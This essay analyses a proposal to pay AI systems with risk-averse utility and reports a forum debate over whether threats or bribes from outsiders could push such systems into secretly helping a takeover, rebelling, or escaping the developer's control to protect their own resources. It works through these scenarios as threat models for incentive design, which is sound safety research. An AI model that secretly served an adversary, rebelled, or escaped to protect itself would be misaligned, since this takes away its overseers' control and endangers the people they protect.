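In the online discussion of Forethought's proposal, Wei Dai imagines that a foreign adversary sends the system a message. The adversary threatens to strike the system's data centers and leave it with nothing unless it secretly helps the adversary take over the world. It also promises to protect the system's resources forever if the takeover succeeds. Dai expects a system that values resources for their own sake to give in, because that looks like the best way to avoid catastrophe.

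This is a worry because a system with $1,000 is in the same position as the satiable target with 100 units. The system would pay up to about $540 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing everything, while a linear system would pay at most $10.

Greater wealth would not make the system harder to coerce, though it usually does for other targets. Even with $1 million, the system would pay about $540 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $1,000, while a person with the same wealth and logarithmic utility would pay little more than $10. Thornley and MacAskill count this constant risk aversion as an advantage of CARA, because a system does not become more willing to rebel as it gets richer.

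Generous pay also gives a threatener more to take. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, to leave a margin for error. To avoid a 1 percent chance of ruin, a system with $394 would give up at most about $41, but one with $39,400 would give up about $38,900.

Thornley and MacAskill's paper argues that risk aversion helps a system resist bribes from outsiders. A system that sees a 51 percent chance of getting $394 from its developer will turn down a 50 percent chance of getting the universe from someone else. Another commenter, Alex Mallen, still thought that adversaries could easily manipulate risk-averse systems. Thornley replied that once offers reach about $500, such a system cares almost entirely about how credible they are, whereas an adversary could win over a less risk-averse system with a huge promise it barely believed. But a ceiling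 on utility limits only what an outsider can offer. A threat of ruin still works because it involves losses on the steep part of the utility curve, where each dollar matters more.

Thornley replies to Dai that the developer can also leave the system with nothing, and can tie that penalty to disobedience more credibly than an outsider can. The developer controls the system's pay, can see more of what it does, and may have a long record of keeping its commitments. An outsider might not know whether the system had complied. The outsider would also have to do something much more extreme than stop a salary, and might fail.

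Suppose that if the system refuses, there is a 1 percent chance that the outsider destroys everything it has. Complying would reduce that chance to 0.2 percent but add a 5 percent chance that the developer finds out and cuts the system off. The system should refuse, because complying makes ruin about five times as likely.

A linear system would refuse too. Both choices put the same $1,000 at risk, so only the probabilities matter and the curvature of the utility function makes no difference. Curvature would matter if the outsider also promised $1 million and the system thought there was a 1 percent chance that the promise was honest. That promise is worth $10,000 on average to a linear system, which would now comply, but almost nothing to a CARA system. Risk aversion therefore makes a system easier to coerce when the outsider wants its money, but not when the outsider wants a service that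 endangers its pay. The developer could protect the money in the same way, by attaching a 5 percent chance of losing everything to handing over even one dollar. The system would then not pay to escape a threat that had a 1 percent chance of being carried out.

### Red and blue paperclips

So far, the system's worst outcome has been to have nothing. Thornley and MacAskill also describe a system that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Each dollar can make one blue paperclip or prevent one red one. The system's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. This system has the same attitude to money as before, but its utility has no lower bound.

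With 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones, the risk-averse system's utility is about −485 million. Thornley and MacAskill point out that it would give up an almost certain chance of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome. A threatener could exploit this. With $1,000, the system would pay about $177 to remove such a threat, while a linear system would pay a tiny fraction of a cent. To remove the same chance of 3,000 red paperclips, the risk-averse system would pay the full $1,000.

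The utility curve that makes this system so vulnerable also makes partial remedies very valuable to it. Adding 394 blue paperclips to the 2,000 red ones reduces the loss of utility by about 98 percent. Thornley and MacAskill call this mitigating a catastrophe and use it to argue that the system would not rebel to prevent one.

In their example, a successful rebellion would prevent 2,000 red paperclips that otherwise have a 20 percent chance of appearing. Since half of rebellions fail, rebelling leaves a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Cooperating leaves the full 20 percent, but gives the system a 51 percent chance of getting $394 to spend on blue paperclips. The chance of a catastrophe with no blue paperclips is therefore 9.8 percent, slightly lower than if it rebels, so the system cooperates.

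### The comparison of two ratios

Thornley applies the same idea to threats. The system mainly wants to avoid unmitigated catastrophe, which happens only if the outsider carries out the threat and the system also fails to mitigate the harm. Let t be the chance that the outsider carries out the threat and f the chance that the harm then goes unmitigated. Each can depend on whether the system complies or refuses. The system complies if

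t(comply) × f(comply) < t(refuse) × f(refuse),

or, rearranged,

f(comply) / f(refuse) < t(refuse) / t(comply).

The left side, the developer's ratio, measures how many times more likely the harm is to go unmitigated if the system complies than if it refuses, since the developer may respond to compliance by withholding the pay that would fund mitigation. The right side, the outsider's ratio, measures how many times more likely the outsider is to carry out the threat if the system refuses than if it complies. The system complies only if the outsider's ratio is larger.

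| | System refuses | System complies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider carries out the threat | 2% | 0.5% | 4 |
| Harm goes unmitigated | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Both happen | 0.10% | 0.25% | |

In this example the developer's ratio is 10 and the outsider's is 4, so the system refuses. If the developer were worse at telling whether the system had complied, the chance of unmitigated harm after compliance might be only 10 percent. The developer's ratio would then be 2, so the system would give in.

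The outsider's overall credibility makes no difference here, so doubting the threat doesn't protect the system. If the outsider's chances of acting were 0.02 and 0.005 percent, its ratio would still be 4 and the system would make the same choice. That choice depends on how closely the outsider's actions depend on what the system does. Thornley expects developers' actions to depend on it more closely, because developers can observe the system better and have a record of paying.

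The formula treats mitigated harm as no harm, which slightly favors the developer. A payment of $394 leaves about 2 percent of the harm, and counting that remainder lowers the developer's ratio in the example from 10 to about 7.4. With payments of this size, the ratio can never exceed about 51, however reliable the developer is. A payment of $1,000 would raise that limit to about 22,000. Larger payments give outsiders more money to extract, but they also make it harder for outsiders to win the system's help.

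### Harms that no payment can mitigate

Dai replies that a threatener could choose a harm that nobody can mitigate. In his example, the threatener launches a million red paperclips into space and then triggers a nuclear war, so that nobody can ever make blue ones. Mitigation fails whether or not the system complies, so the developer's ratio is about 1. The threatener then only has to be slightly less likely to act if the system obeys, and it needs hardly any credibility.

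This threat is so strong because the war prevents anyone from making blue paperclips afterwards, though any that already existed and survived would still count. Its strength doesn't come from the number of red paperclips, since on this curve 394 blue ones remove 98 percent of the loss whether there are 2,000 red ones or a million.

Thornley accepts Dai's point but suggests that the developer could promise extra pay to any system that produced credible evidence of a threat. If the system could spend the money before the attack, on something the attack would not destroy, refusing would again make unmitigated harm much less likely than complying would.

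He also suggests that the developer could threaten to create a few red paperclips if it catches the system working for an adversary. Suppose it threatens to create 500. These would make the loss about 148 times as large, however many the outsider creates. If the outsider carries out its threat 2 percent of the time after refusal and 0.5 percent of the time after compliance, the system will refuse if it thinks the developer has more than about a 2 percent chance of catching it. This assumes that the developer never punishes a loyal system by mistake. The outsider cannot restore its advantage just by threatening 500 more, because it might also carry out the larger threat by mistake after the system complied.

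Dai had argued that a developer would have to match the adversary's threat, and that no developer would find this ethical. The developer's threat in Thornley's version is much smaller, but he is unsure whether developers would accept even that, and he thinks the other protections might make it unnecessary. It would also leave the system facing threats from both the developer and the adversary.

Another option is to avoid giving a system values like these. A lower bound on its utility would limit the threats against it. Thornley and MacAskill also advise against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare, partly because such a system might do terrible things to prevent tiny risks of something worse. They prefer systems that value following instructions within limits. For such a system, a catastrophe would be an egregious act of disobedience. An outsider would find it harder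 to coerce the system into betraying its developer, because the betrayal could itself be the catastrophe.

### Thresholds

Dai also questioned whether a system that cared about paperclips would be risk-averse about money. He suggested that if the system believed there was an alien species that loves red paperclips and will not negotiate, money for fighting the aliens would be exponentially valuable. Thornley answered that if each dollar destroys one red paperclip, each dollar still adds about 1 percent less utility than the one before. Dai agreed that his argument was wrong and offered another.

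In the new version, the winner of a war either fills the universe with red paperclips or prevents any from being made. Money is nearly worthless to the system until it has almost enough to win, and around that point each extra dollar is worth more than the last. Suppose victory takes $10,000 and the system has $1,000. It would stake all of it on a one-in-ten chance of reaching $10,000, even though its utility over paperclips is concave. A threat to take its $1,000 would have little effect, but an outsider could get its help by offering a small chance of victory.

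Thornley agrees that this follows if only winning the war could help, but he finds that unlikely. He thinks even a fairly small chance that money could mitigate the catastrophe in some other way would make the system risk-averse again. The chance required depends on the gamble. In the example, staking the $1,000 avoids the worst outcome 10 percent of the time, so the system will keep the money only if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the money could help without a victory.

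### Whether the developer is a threatener too

Thornley's defense relies on the developer's power to leave the system with nothing. Dai argues that the system would then obey mainly because of this power, not the pay. The utility curve supports him, since for a system that already has $1,000, losing everything is about 22,000 times as bad as gaining another $394 is good.

He compares the arrangement to capturing an object that a scientist treasures, then threatening to destroy the object unless the scientist works for nominal pay. Thornley instead compares the system to a person who earns more than $1 billion a year and will lose the job if caught undermining the employer. He says that the system really wants its pay, and that the developer keeps giving it something valuable rather than taking something away.

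The disagreement is partly about the baseline used to distinguish a threat from a withdrawn offer. Stopping an AI system's future wages looks like withdrawing an offer, while confiscating its savings looks like carrying out a threat. Thornley and MacAskill count both future wages and savings as part of the system's wealth, so losing the same value of either affects its choice equally.

Dai's more practical concern is that human error, institutional decay or a change in politics might leave the system with nothing from the developer even if it behaves well. A 1 percent chance of this each year would add up to about 40 percent over 50 years. A system that could escape and protect itself with only a 20 percent risk of failure might then prefer to try.

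Thornley replies that diminishing value makes the system behave as if it were short-sighted. However much it has, it mostly wants about $400 more. At $10 a day, it would earn that in 40 days, and a 1 percent annual risk comes to only about 0.1 percent over that time. An escape attempt with a 20 percent chance of failure would put the next $400 at much greater risk. Dhoot and colleagues found that their training made all four models favor immediate rewards more, although impatience is not the same as diminishing value.

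The reply works best if the system can spend its pay on things the developer cannot later destroy. A system that spends its wages on making blue paperclips keeps them even if the wages stop. But a system that values the resources it holds, as in Dai's first example, could lose everything at any time. Earning another $400 would not make its savings safer, so it would still have a reason to look for a more reliable protector.
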